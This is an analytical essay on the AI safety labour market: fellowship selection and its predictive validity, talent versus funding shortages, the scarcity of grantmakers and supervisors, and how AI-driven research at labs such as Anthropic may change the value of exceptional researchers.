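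AI safety fellowships, which pay people to do research with a mentor for a few months, have to make this kind of prediction about thousands of applicants. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found, using data she had not yet published, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3%. MATS, one of the largest, had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to an unsigned analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (2026). The analysis isn't on MATS's own website, but it appears to draw on the programme's records.

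The MATS analysis is a rare attempt to check whether a fellowship's choices were right. Mentors had rated the fellows in earlier cohorts on their research, knowledge and motivation. The analysis tested how much of the variation in these ratings the applications could explain, and found 8% in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with enough data. Five useless predictors would, on average, explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people by chance, so the applications may not have predicted the ratings at all in the first cohort.

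In the MATS analysis, an applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor. A coding test did much worse. An accepted applicant outscored a rejected one 70 to 78% of the time, but among those accepted, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

That goes too far, because mentors could rate only the people who got in, and this range restriction would hide much of any real relationship. An applicant who got in despite a poor coding score probably had some other strength, such as good papers, which would hide even more of it. With about 70 fellows in a cohort, a true correlation of 0.15 could easily look like zero. A little evidence also favours the test, though it concerns which applicants mentors wanted rather than how good their research was. In 2026, 14 applicants reached the final stage because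 of excellent coding scores. The MATS analysis found that mentors wanted five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had got there by the normal route.

More applicants didn't obviously lead to better fellows. Completed applications rose by about half between the seventh and ninth cohorts, but mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors may be comparing fellows with others in the same cohort, which would keep the ratings flat even if the fellows improved.

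### How high to set the bar

The main reason for fellowships to be selective is that experienced mentors are scarce, and a struggling fellow takes up at least as much of a mentor's time as an excellent one. Choosing the wrong people can also do harm later, because employers treat a place on a well-known fellowship as evidence of ability, and in some work a single error by a careless researcher can do real damage.

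In the example with 1,000 applicants, the programme finds one person in the top 1% for every 16 of its first 30 places, and one for every 32 of the next 70. Lowering the bar to fill those 70 places therefore finds exceptional people at about half the rate. This is worthwhile if one such person is worth more than the mentors' time for 32 places, or if the other 31 fellows also do useful work. If research output is as unequal as counts of scientific papers suggest, one exceptional person could easily be worth that time. If the best researchers are only a few times as good as the median, as in the AI Futures model, then whether to lower the bar probably depends on how useful the other 31 fellows' work is.

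Programmes may set the bar too high because they notice when a fellow does badly but rarely find out when a rejected applicant would have done well. Those applicants usually go and do something else.

Zurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. If a place would otherwise stay empty, the programme should compare admitting the next applicant with leaving the place empty, not compare the applicant with its average fellow. It should still screen applicants, since the MATS analysis suggests that application scores are fairly good at identifying people whom no mentor will want. Ranking the strongest fifth of applicants is largely guesswork, so a programme that spends a long time deciding whether someone is 25th or 45th on its list is probably wasting its time.

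### Paid trials

A fellowship can also admit extra people for a short trial and then choose among them. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, selects his MATS fellows this way. Applicants first spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. About 32 of them then get a paid five-week trial, which ends with two weeks of full-time research in pairs (Nanda, 2025, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*). He then picks about eight for a 12-week programme, based mostly on their work in those two weeks.

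In one cohort, five of the eight people had almost no experience in this kind of research. Nanda reports that some of them had done impressive work by halfway through the programme, including on why models trained to write insecure code turn hostile. Selecting people by their past papers would probably have missed them. But he calls his own judgements "super noisy", and he hasn't compared the people he chose with similar people he turned down.

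A trial can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose the programme in the example invites the 100 applicants with the highest application scores to a trial and keeps the 30 who do best. If the trial also has a validity of 0.4 but its errors differ from those of the application score, the final 30 average about 1.1 standard deviations above the applicant mean, compared with 0.9 from the application score alone. If the trial's validity is 0.6, they average 1.3, and the programme finds about three of the best ten instead of two. A trial for all 1,000 applicants would raise the average only to about 1.4, so it makes sense to screen applications first.

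Nobody seems to have measured how well such a trial predicts performance in AI safety research. Work-sample tests correlate only 0.33 with job performance in ordinary hiring, but they are usually far shorter than five weeks. The MATS analysis provides a little evidence. Fourteen of Nanda's trainees applied through the normal route in 2026 and had application scores below the cutoff, yet mentors later ranked eight of them. The training may have revealed ability that the applications had hidden, or Nanda may have ranked people he already liked.

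A trial also helps with selection only if the programme is willing to drop some participants. Nanda keeps about a quarter of his trial group. MATS offers fellows an extension after the main programme and has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who apply, according to its *Summer 2026* page. The extension gives most fellows more time to develop, but it does little to identify the exceptional ones.

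Trials take up a lot of applicants' time. If 500 people each spend 12 hours on the first task, that adds up to about three working years, and most of them don't get a place. People with full-time jobs or children may not be able to take part in the five weeks at all. But among those who didn't get through in one cohort, five found other mentors as a result of the trial, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their projects into papers.

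A two-week project may also favour the wrong people for some kinds of work. In Wentworth's story about streetlighting, Bob would probably do well in such a trial, and Alice could easily come last.

Applicants can get something like repeated trials by applying to several fellowships. In the example, an applicant in the top 1% has about a 19% chance of getting in. If they apply to five equally selective programmes that decide independently, their chance of at least one offer rises to about 65%. An average applicant's chance rises from 2% to 10%.

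Programmes could avoid a lot of repeated work by sharing what they learn about applicants. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write recommendation letters for strong candidates they turn down, which other fellowships could use in place of part of their own review. Zurek suggests letting people who narrowly miss a place go straight to the interview stage elsewhere. Sharing favourable assessments gives applicants another chance, but if fellowships also shared low scores, one programme's mistake could hurt an applicant's chances at all the others, and applying to several would help little.

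## Whether AI safety is short of talent or of money

AI safety fellowships turn away nearly everyone who applies, yet safety organisations have complained for more than a decade that they can't find enough good people. Donors should fund more salaries if the field lacks money, but if it lacks people, their money may sit unused unless somebody spends it on training or recruitment.

An organisation is funding-constrained if it turns away people it considers good enough because it can't afford to pay them. It is talent-constrained if, at the pay it currently offers, it couldn't hire anyone suitable even with more money. If a donor gave each kind of organisation $1 million, the funding-constrained one would hire people within weeks, while the talent-constrained one would still be advertising the same jobs a year later.

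An organisation can be short of both talent and money, or of neither, as 80,000 Hours pointed out in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* (2018). A charity may have money and good applicants but no manager with time to supervise another person. Several organisations told 80,000 Hours that year that neither money nor talent was holding them back.

80,000 Hours has sometimes used a different definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could work there would help it more by doing so than by "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating. The answer then depends on how much that person could earn, so the same charity might count as talent-constrained when the candidate is a teacher but not when the candidate is a trader.

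### What a higher salary costs

An economist might doubt that talent shortages exist, because a high enough salary should end them. VipulNaik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, asked why organisations that would give up huge sums for a superstar don't offer those sums to the superstar. Perhaps these organisations lack talent only because they refuse to pay enough for it.

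The usual answer is that a higher salary for new people means a higher salary for everyone. Suppose an organisation can attract five suitable researchers at $300,000 a year and seven at $600,000, and that it has to pay them all the same. Its salary bill rises from $1.5 million to $4.2 million, so the two extra researchers cost $1.35 million each. In general:

cost of each extra hire = new salary + (existing staff × pay rise) / extra hires

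Here that is $600,000 plus half of the $1.5 million rise for the original five, or $1.35 million. An organisation that values another researcher at $1 million would pay that person $600,000, but it would lose money by raising everyone's pay to get them. It can therefore honestly say it would give up $1 million for another researcher, and still not offer higher pay.

Small pay rises have the same problem. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's pay by 10% to attract one more person. Hiring that person then costs about twice the old salary.

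The calculation depends on equal pay. Frontier labs pay some researchers many times what their colleagues get, but charities find this harder. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* describes a 2017 survey in which about a third of the leaders of effective altruist organisations worried that paying a new hire more would mean raising existing salaries to avoid resentment. A commenter on VipulNaik's post argued that existing salaries can rise even if nobody cares about fairness, because colleagues who know what the organisation is willing to pay can bargain for the same.

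Some employers should still raise pay despite this calculation. If another researcher is worth $2 million to the organisation, it should pay the $1.35 million. But if the two recruits come from other safety organisations, the field as a whole gains nobody and probably pays more for the same people.

Two people at MIRI replied to VipulNaik from experience. Yudkowsky thought the main obstacle to high salaries was the effect of unequal pay on morale, followed by an irrational dislike of high pay, and only then a lack of talented people. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's chief executive at the time, agreed with that order. He admitted that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries and that MIRI's board had been right to be less timid. He also worried that donors might prefer "martyr-ish" pay. So some of MIRI's shortage of talent came from its choices about pay, even though it believed it needed some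 of the rarest people in the world.

High pay also doesn't help an employer recognise good people. Another commenter thought the real shortage was of people whose talent employers could reliably recognise, and someone else added that higher salaries give impostors more reason to apply. Carl Shulman said that law firms and banks deal with this by paying new recruits much less than partners and promoting only those who prove themselves. A safety charity could try the same, but it would need enough senior staff to judge the recruits.

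### The debate over talent gaps

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that effective altruists thought too much about donations and too little about doing the work themselves. AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Research centres in Oxford and Cambridge had raised large grants but might not be able to fill all their posts. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones.

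He thought this was common in science, because the best young researchers can usually find a post already. Extra money then funds weaker candidates, who add much less if the best researchers are much more productive than the median. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedicine how much yearly funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions.

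For AI safety, though, Todd's evidence showed mainly that one small funding round had run out of good proposals. Some donors also doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem, and that doubt may have held them back as much as a shortage of people to fund.

Surveys seemed to support him. In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much in donations they would give up to keep a recent hire. The median answer was several hundred thousand dollars for a junior employee and millions for a senior one. Yet these organisations had hired only about 30 to 50 people in the previous year, and they sometimes rejected applicants who looked qualified.

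80,000 Hours tried to explain this in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. A recent hire has already been selected and partly trained, so they are worth much more than a stranger who might not work out. Small organisations also limit how fast they grow. One with 20 staff that wants to grow by at most a quarter each year can add only five people. It might pay a lot for a better fifth recruit and still turn away a good sixth. 80,000 Hours conceded that asking about past hires had probably been a mistake. The answers could also be high because an organisation didn't know what to do with more donations, and so would lose little by giving them up.

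By late 2018, 80,000 Hours wanted people to name the specific skills a field lacked instead of calling it talent-constrained. For AI, it listed machine learning researchers who could define new lines of work, managers who could run small organisations, strategists who could make sense of a confusing new field, and people who could work in influential government jobs. It also warned that a shortage doesn't make jobs easy to get. If a typical employer accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, one that triples its acceptance rate because of a shortage still rejects at least 70%.

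In February 2019 an anonymous applicant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about a year of failed job applications. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* quotes another applicant, a graduate of one of the world's top universities who had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months. In that year's survey, organisations still rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of money at 1.

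Money then became even easier to get for a while. In early 2022 the people behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a charitable fund that quickly committed more than $100 million, partly to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and researchers who were counting on the fund had to look for money elsewhere. A field can switch from a shortage of talent to a shortage of money, or back, in a week, but training a researcher takes years, so this year's shortage is a poor guide for someone choosing a career.

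### Too few people to supervise

Researchers are now entering the field in large numbers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek's April 2026 review of the evidence, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships this year. Nobody has a reliable count of the people already working on AI safety. In a comment on a later post about funding, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from older estimates and got about 1,400 full-time workers, which a professional grantmaker thought was too low. If both figures are roughly right, this year's fellows could outnumber the field's existing full-time workers. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of new researchers is probably smaller.

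Organisations can't absorb so many beginners. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about staffing needs. The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore try to hire people who need hardly any supervision, and they give more weight to a recommendation from a researcher they know than to publications or interviews.

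A field can be short of researchers and still turn away most applicants. Suppose it has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and a junior takes five years to become senior. The field has room for 300 juniors, and about 60 of them become senior each year. Each new senior frees one junior place and can supervise three more people, so 240 places open that year. If 1,000 good juniors apply, 760 are turned away. More money for junior salaries wouldn't change this, but 50 experienced supervisors from outside the field would create 150 places immediately.

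Some of the supervisors can be research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their projects. Zurek reports that such managers are especially hard to find, and argues that someone can be excellent at this work without being a great researcher.

The MATS study summarises interviewees' impressions rather than counting vacancies, and few of the interviewees work on policy. MATS chose whom to interview and benefits if people think fellowships are important. The main finding is still fairly credible, because a programme that trains junior researchers would have preferred to report a different one. A reader who asked whether MATS's previous study, from 2024, had predicted hiring correctly was told that MATS hadn't formally checked.

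Not every organisation fits the pattern. Some of the larger ones could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. At frontier labs, compute may be a tighter limit than people, and the labs often choose their own engineers for jobs that put safety methods into products. Those jobs require years of experience with large software systems, which a three-month fellowship can't provide.

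### Generalists

Several people who recruit for AI safety say that generalists are harder to find than researchers. By generalists they mean people who run operations, manage programmes, recruit staff or start organisations. Organisers of a new training programme for generalists have claimed that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while many other jobs attract five at most, out of hundreds who apply. They made this claim while recruiting for the programme, and based it on their own experience and conversations, not on a systematic count.

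Zurek heard similar complaints. Employers want someone who is both experienced and committed to reducing the risks from AI, but most of the people they find are only one or the other. Fellowships, the usual way into the field, make this worse because most of them select for research skill. Research jobs also tend to pay better, so even the students who organise university AI safety groups mostly want to become researchers.

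People in AI safety disagree about how long an experienced outsider needs to learn enough to work in the field. Some people who hire generalists think a few weeks is enough for most roles. If so, the shortage exists largely because employers search in too small a community. Zurek thinks people who help the field to grow need much more, including a wide network and a good sense of strategy, and says employers have almost no groups outside the field to recruit them from. Two commenters found this hard to believe, and one pointed out that the environmental movement has been building organisations for over a century and that tens of thousands of people do this kind of work for other causes.

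The commenters have the stronger argument for most of these jobs. A person who has run a 50-person charity knows how to hire, budget and settle disputes, and those skills take far longer to learn than a working knowledge of AI safety. The exception is someone who decides which research to support, because they could do harm if their view of the field is confident but shallow.

Some specialists may be scarce too. Zurek notes that AI labs sought information security skills for nearly half of their jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, but very few programmes train people in them. Policy organisations seem to need people who understand both AI and government. They often have to live in a particular capital, and some jobs require citizenship or a security clearance. Zurek was least sure of this part of her review because there is so little public information about hiring in policy.

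### A billion dollars and too few people to give it away

The largest recent figure for AI safety funding comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), by Muehlhauser, who now works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In May 2026 he expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main funder, Good Ventures. That is about ninety times the two gifts that Todd wrote about in 2015. He also wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years.

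Even more money may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic has filed to sell shares, and Zurek expects a sale to bring the field more money than it is ready to manage. How much Anthropic's staff will give, and to which causes, is still unknown.

Muehlhauser thinks the main obstacle is a lack of grantmakers, the people who assess applications and look for new projects to fund. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people do this work in AI safety worldwide. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He argued that if it hires one fewer grantmaker, that money will usually sit unspent for another year. The delay could matter a great deal if AGI is close.

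The salary objection is much stronger for grantmakers than for researchers. Even if an extra grantmaker cost $1.35 million, as in the example above, that would be less than 5% of the $30 million they direct. A funder could easily pay more, so pay is unlikely to be the main obstacle to hiring. Muehlhauser's explanation was that Coefficient Giving has a high standard for the role and its managers have little time to train people who might not meet it. One commenter replied that Coefficient Giving should then hire more managers.

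Other readers doubted that grantmakers were scarce. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to give away millions, without requiring years of experience. Muehlhauser answered that an organisation might have had a grant recently, might be looking for other donors so as not to depend on one, might have good uses for more money but not good enough ones, or might be waiting for someone at Coefficient Giving to have time to look at it.

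To an organisation waiting for a grant, a shortage of grantmakers looks the same as a shortage of money. Zurek estimates that well over half of charitable funding for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some kinds of project. Good projects of those kinds may be short of money even in a year when their field has more than ever.

Abramovitch divided his estimate of 1,400 workers by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers each, or roughly three organisations of ten people, which didn't seem like too many for one grantmaker to handle. Staff at Coefficient Giving replied that they now spend much of their time starting new organisations. They decide what the field is missing, find a founder and help them start, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

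Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the case for more grantmakers depended on whether this approach works, and hadn't seen enough evidence to be very confident that it does. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far but gives no figures. If there is plenty of money and few strong applicants, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because too few people had applied, yet an applicant later quoted a rejection email that mentioned more than 1,500 applications, which made some readers angry. *80,000 Hours says we need more people* describes a job-seeker's similar experience, with hundreds of applicants for every job who seem to have elite credentials. These accounts don't disprove a shortage of talent, because neither credentials nor the number of applicants shows how many people could do the work. But an employer who says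 that almost none of them could isn't a neutral judge.

The same few organisations produce most of this evidence. Zurek warns that her review relies heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, and the MATS study acknowledges donations from Coefficient Giving. Two reports of the same shortage may therefore come from people who regularly talk to each other. A count of vacancies that stayed open for six months, with the salary offered and the number of applicants interviewed, would be better evidence than more interviews.

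### Experience or exceptional ability

The evidence so far suggests that AI safety has plenty of junior researchers, whose main need is supervision. The field is probably short of people to supervise research, run organisations, secure computer systems and deal with governments. Grantmakers may also be scarce, although that claim comes mainly from the organisation trying to hire them. Money is short for projects that the largest funder can't or won't support, or hasn't yet looked at.

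Most of the people AI safety is short of are scarce because of their experience, and some of that shortage is due to pay. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* explains that low pay puts off experienced people most because they can earn more elsewhere, are more likely to have children and a mortgage, and may care less about belonging to an admired group. It cites a 2013 comparison in which the median Stanford business graduate earned $400,000 at 38, while the average head of a hunger charity earned $84,000. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* criticizes demanding executive jobs that pay near the bottom of the market. It reports that most outstanding mid-career people would accept less for work they believed in, but only up to a point.

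Raising pay also costs least for these jobs. An organisation with ten researchers and one head of operations can double the head of operations' salary without giving the researchers a rise, as long as the researchers accept that the job is different from theirs. The $1.35 million problem arises when an employer wants more people in a role it has already filled.

Some people have done well with little experience. Muehlhauser reports that several of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers joined straight from university or graduate school and directed large sums within 18 months, though a commenter noted that those he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford, so they were not typical graduates. When MIRI hired Nate Soares, he had no research publications and had learned the relevant logic only a few months earlier. He later ran the organisation. In these cases ability seems to have mattered more than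 years of work. But Muehlhauser says he can take on only so many beginners before he needs more experienced managers, and MATS found the same problem in research.

Exceptional ability is most likely to be the bottleneck when someone has to start a new line of research. The people MATS interviewed thought research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. But most technical organisations at the time preferred people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme, which suggests that they were not mainly short of brilliant ideas.

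It should be clearer by 2031 which shortage is greater, because many of the people now finishing fellowships will have five years' experience by then. If organisations that pay well still can't find supervisors, a lack of experience was not the main problem.

Employers' answers show only whom they want to hire, so they can't settle whether alignment is short of talent or of money. If Yudkowsky is right that hardly anyone can recognise real progress on alignment, safety organisations could fill every vacancy with people they were happy to hire and still have no one who could solve the problem.

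## How the value of able researchers changes when AI does research

The AI safety field may not have five years to turn this year's fellows into supervisors, because AI systems already do a lot of the research at the companies that build them. People disagree about whether this will raise or lower the value of exceptional researchers.

One prediction is that AI will replace researchers' judgment, so that differences in their research taste will stop mattering if AI comes to choose experiments better than all of them. Something similar happened with arithmetic in astronomy. Observatories once employed people to calculate the positions of planets, and valued those who were quick and accurate. Computers now do these calculations far better than anyone, so astronomers are no longer hired for their mental arithmetic.

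The other is amplification. AI may be able to carry out people's ideas but not come up with good ones, which would let the people with the best ideas get much more done. In the AI Futures model, a researcher at the 90th percentile learns about 1.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. If both run ten experiments a year, the better one learns about as much as the median researcher would from 17, a lead of seven. If AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own let each researcher run a hundred, the lead grows to 70, so hiring the better one is worth ten times as much even though the ratio is the same.

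Both could happen at the same lab, which might stop valuing exceptional coding skill but pay more than ever for people who know what to build.

### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where people use no AI, to level 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

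To build this index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude chose the level. Anthropic was therefore assessing itself with its own product. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how valuable that work is. If people still decide what to train next, that one decision could matter more than hundreds of tasks that Claude leads.

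OpenAI uses a different definition. In September 2026 it claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set OpenAI's research priorities. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements, and it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because Anthropic estimated how much of its work AI does, while OpenAI described how long a task its system can handle. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

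The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff, and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

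METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The estimate drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

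Staff gave much higher figures, and those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Answers like these are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a safety-policy threshold concerning AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models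 had already met the threshold in July.

So far, AI seems to amplify researchers more than it replaces them. METR found that people remain in control and that most of the speed-up comes from using AI as a research assistant. McCandlish summarised its view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

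### Whether AI has research taste

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers shared that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, shared it 60% of the time, and the worst model about 41%. Only Fable 5 did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

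The 77% figure makes researchers' taste look more reliable than it is, because it covers only the clearest cases. Before the discussions, researchers who had read the same proposals agreed about which was better only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one person had misread the proposal. More often, they expected different results from the experiments (23%) or gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success (21%). Either many of the proposals were about equally good, or several of these researchers had poor taste.

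TASTE also can't show whether a model has better taste than the people who scored the proposals. A model that was right where they were wrong would lose marks. Part of the models' shortfall may be easy to fix. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on a subset of only 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

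An earlier benchmark, TastyBench, used citations rather than researchers' opinions to test models' research taste. Models ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers from early 2024 by their core ideas, and the benchmark compared their rankings with how quickly each paper had gained citations. The leading models of late 2025 did badly, but citation speed is a poor measure of research taste because it also reflects fame and fashion. Nobody gave researchers the same test, so the results don't show that models are worse at it than researchers.

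Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A copy of Claude that was also given the session's outcome then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It rated the proposals from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 better in 51% of cases, and those from its best model of April 2026 better in 64%. Because the test included only cases where the researcher had chosen badly, it doesn't show that AI has better judgement than people, but it does show that models improved at this task in only five months.

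AI does far better when somebody has already defined success. In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses in its products.

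Agents did worse when experts judged the finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, the task is much closer to an independent researcher's work than improving a score is.

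If AI mostly helps where success is easy to score, it will probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, leaving less time to make AGI safe. Good human judgement about alignment would then become more valuable. Anthropic's figures are a little evidence against AI helping capabilities research more. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute, but 12% of the compute for research that AI was driving.

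### Picking the low apples

Epoch AI's essay on pay borrowed its apple-picking model from two METR researchers, who use it to explain why agents can make fast progress without replacing people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume that people can reach every apple, while agents can reach only the low ones but pick those faster. The share of apples still on the tree is:

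λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The second covers the high apples, which only people can pick, so x_A doesn't appear in it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tree has 100 apples and agents can reach the lowest 60. Each week, a person finds 10% of all the remaining apples, and an agent finds half of the remaining low ones.

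| Weeks of work | Apples picked by a person alone | Apples picked by an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 19 | 45 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 |
| 5 | 41 | 58 |
| 9 | 61 | 60 |
| 20 | 88 | 60 |

In the first week, the agent picks 30 apples, three times as many as a person. Adding a second agent would raise that week's total only to 45, because both would pick from the same low apples. Two people would pick 19, compared with 10 for one person. If a week of either costs the same, the lab should use an agent for three weeks and then switch to a person. After three weeks, 47.5 apples remain, and a person would pick 4.75 of them in the next week, compared with 3.75 for the agent.

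Cunningham and Shetty support this with results from a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One of the best human contributions, a new training algorithm called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements from AI cut the time by about 1% each. But people also made many shallow improvements, such as lowering one setting from 30 to 15.

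It is hard to say how much agents can add before they stall. The same paper gives two estimates for an agent in March 2026, about a week of professional work and about a month, and more capable models have come out since. Each new model can find improvements that the last one couldn't. If a lab releases models often enough, its progress will look smooth even though each model stalls. The idea that each model stalls can therefore fit with METR's finding of a lasting speed-up at Anthropic.

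Progress could even continue without people. The improvements to AI that agents find help to build a more capable agent. If enough of the remaining improvements were only slightly too hard for its predecessor, the new agent will find enough of them to build a more capable one still. If the next improvements are too hard for the new agent as well, progress will depend on people again.

The model treats all people as equally able, but that assumption is easy to change. Suppose an average researcher can reach 70 of the 100 apples and an exceptional one can reach them all. Without agents, the exceptional researcher can eventually pick about 1.4 times as many as the average one. Once agents have picked the lowest 60, the exceptional researcher can still pick 40 and the average one 10, so the ratio rises to four. If agents can reach 70, the average researcher has nothing to add, and if they can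 reach all 100, neither researcher does.

On these assumptions, amplification comes first and replacement later. The gap between researchers widens as AI improves, until AI overtakes the best of them. So even if a lab's star researchers become more valuable every year, they may not stay valuable.

This assumes that people and AI find the same things difficult, which they often don't. Some problems may be easy for an average researcher and out of reach for an agent. An exceptional researcher whose main strength is making code run faster could lose most of their advantage early, while a colleague with ordinary technical skills and a good sense of which results to distrust keeps theirs. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out that agents help people work faster and that experiments need scarce compute.

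### Bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, starts from the tasks that research involves rather than the ideas that remain to be found. He asks how much faster research goes when more intelligence is applied to it, which Dario Amodei has called the "marginal returns to intelligence". If every task is necessary, the slowest ones limit how fast research can go.

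Suppose machines account for a third of a lab's research time and a third of its budget, and people account for the rest. If the machines became infinitely productive, their tasks would take no time and research would go 1.5 times as fast. The lab could also spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks, making those 1.5 times as fast too. Research would then go 2.25 times as fast (1.5 × 1.5), which is the most the lab could gain from machines getting better at the same tasks.

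Taking over more tasks makes a much bigger difference. If infinitely productive AI also did 25% of people's tasks, the remaining tasks would take half the original time, and research would go four times as fast. If it did 90% of them, the rest would take a fifteenth of the original time, and research would go 225 times as fast. A few tasks that AI can't do can therefore affect the speed of research more than how well AI does everything else.

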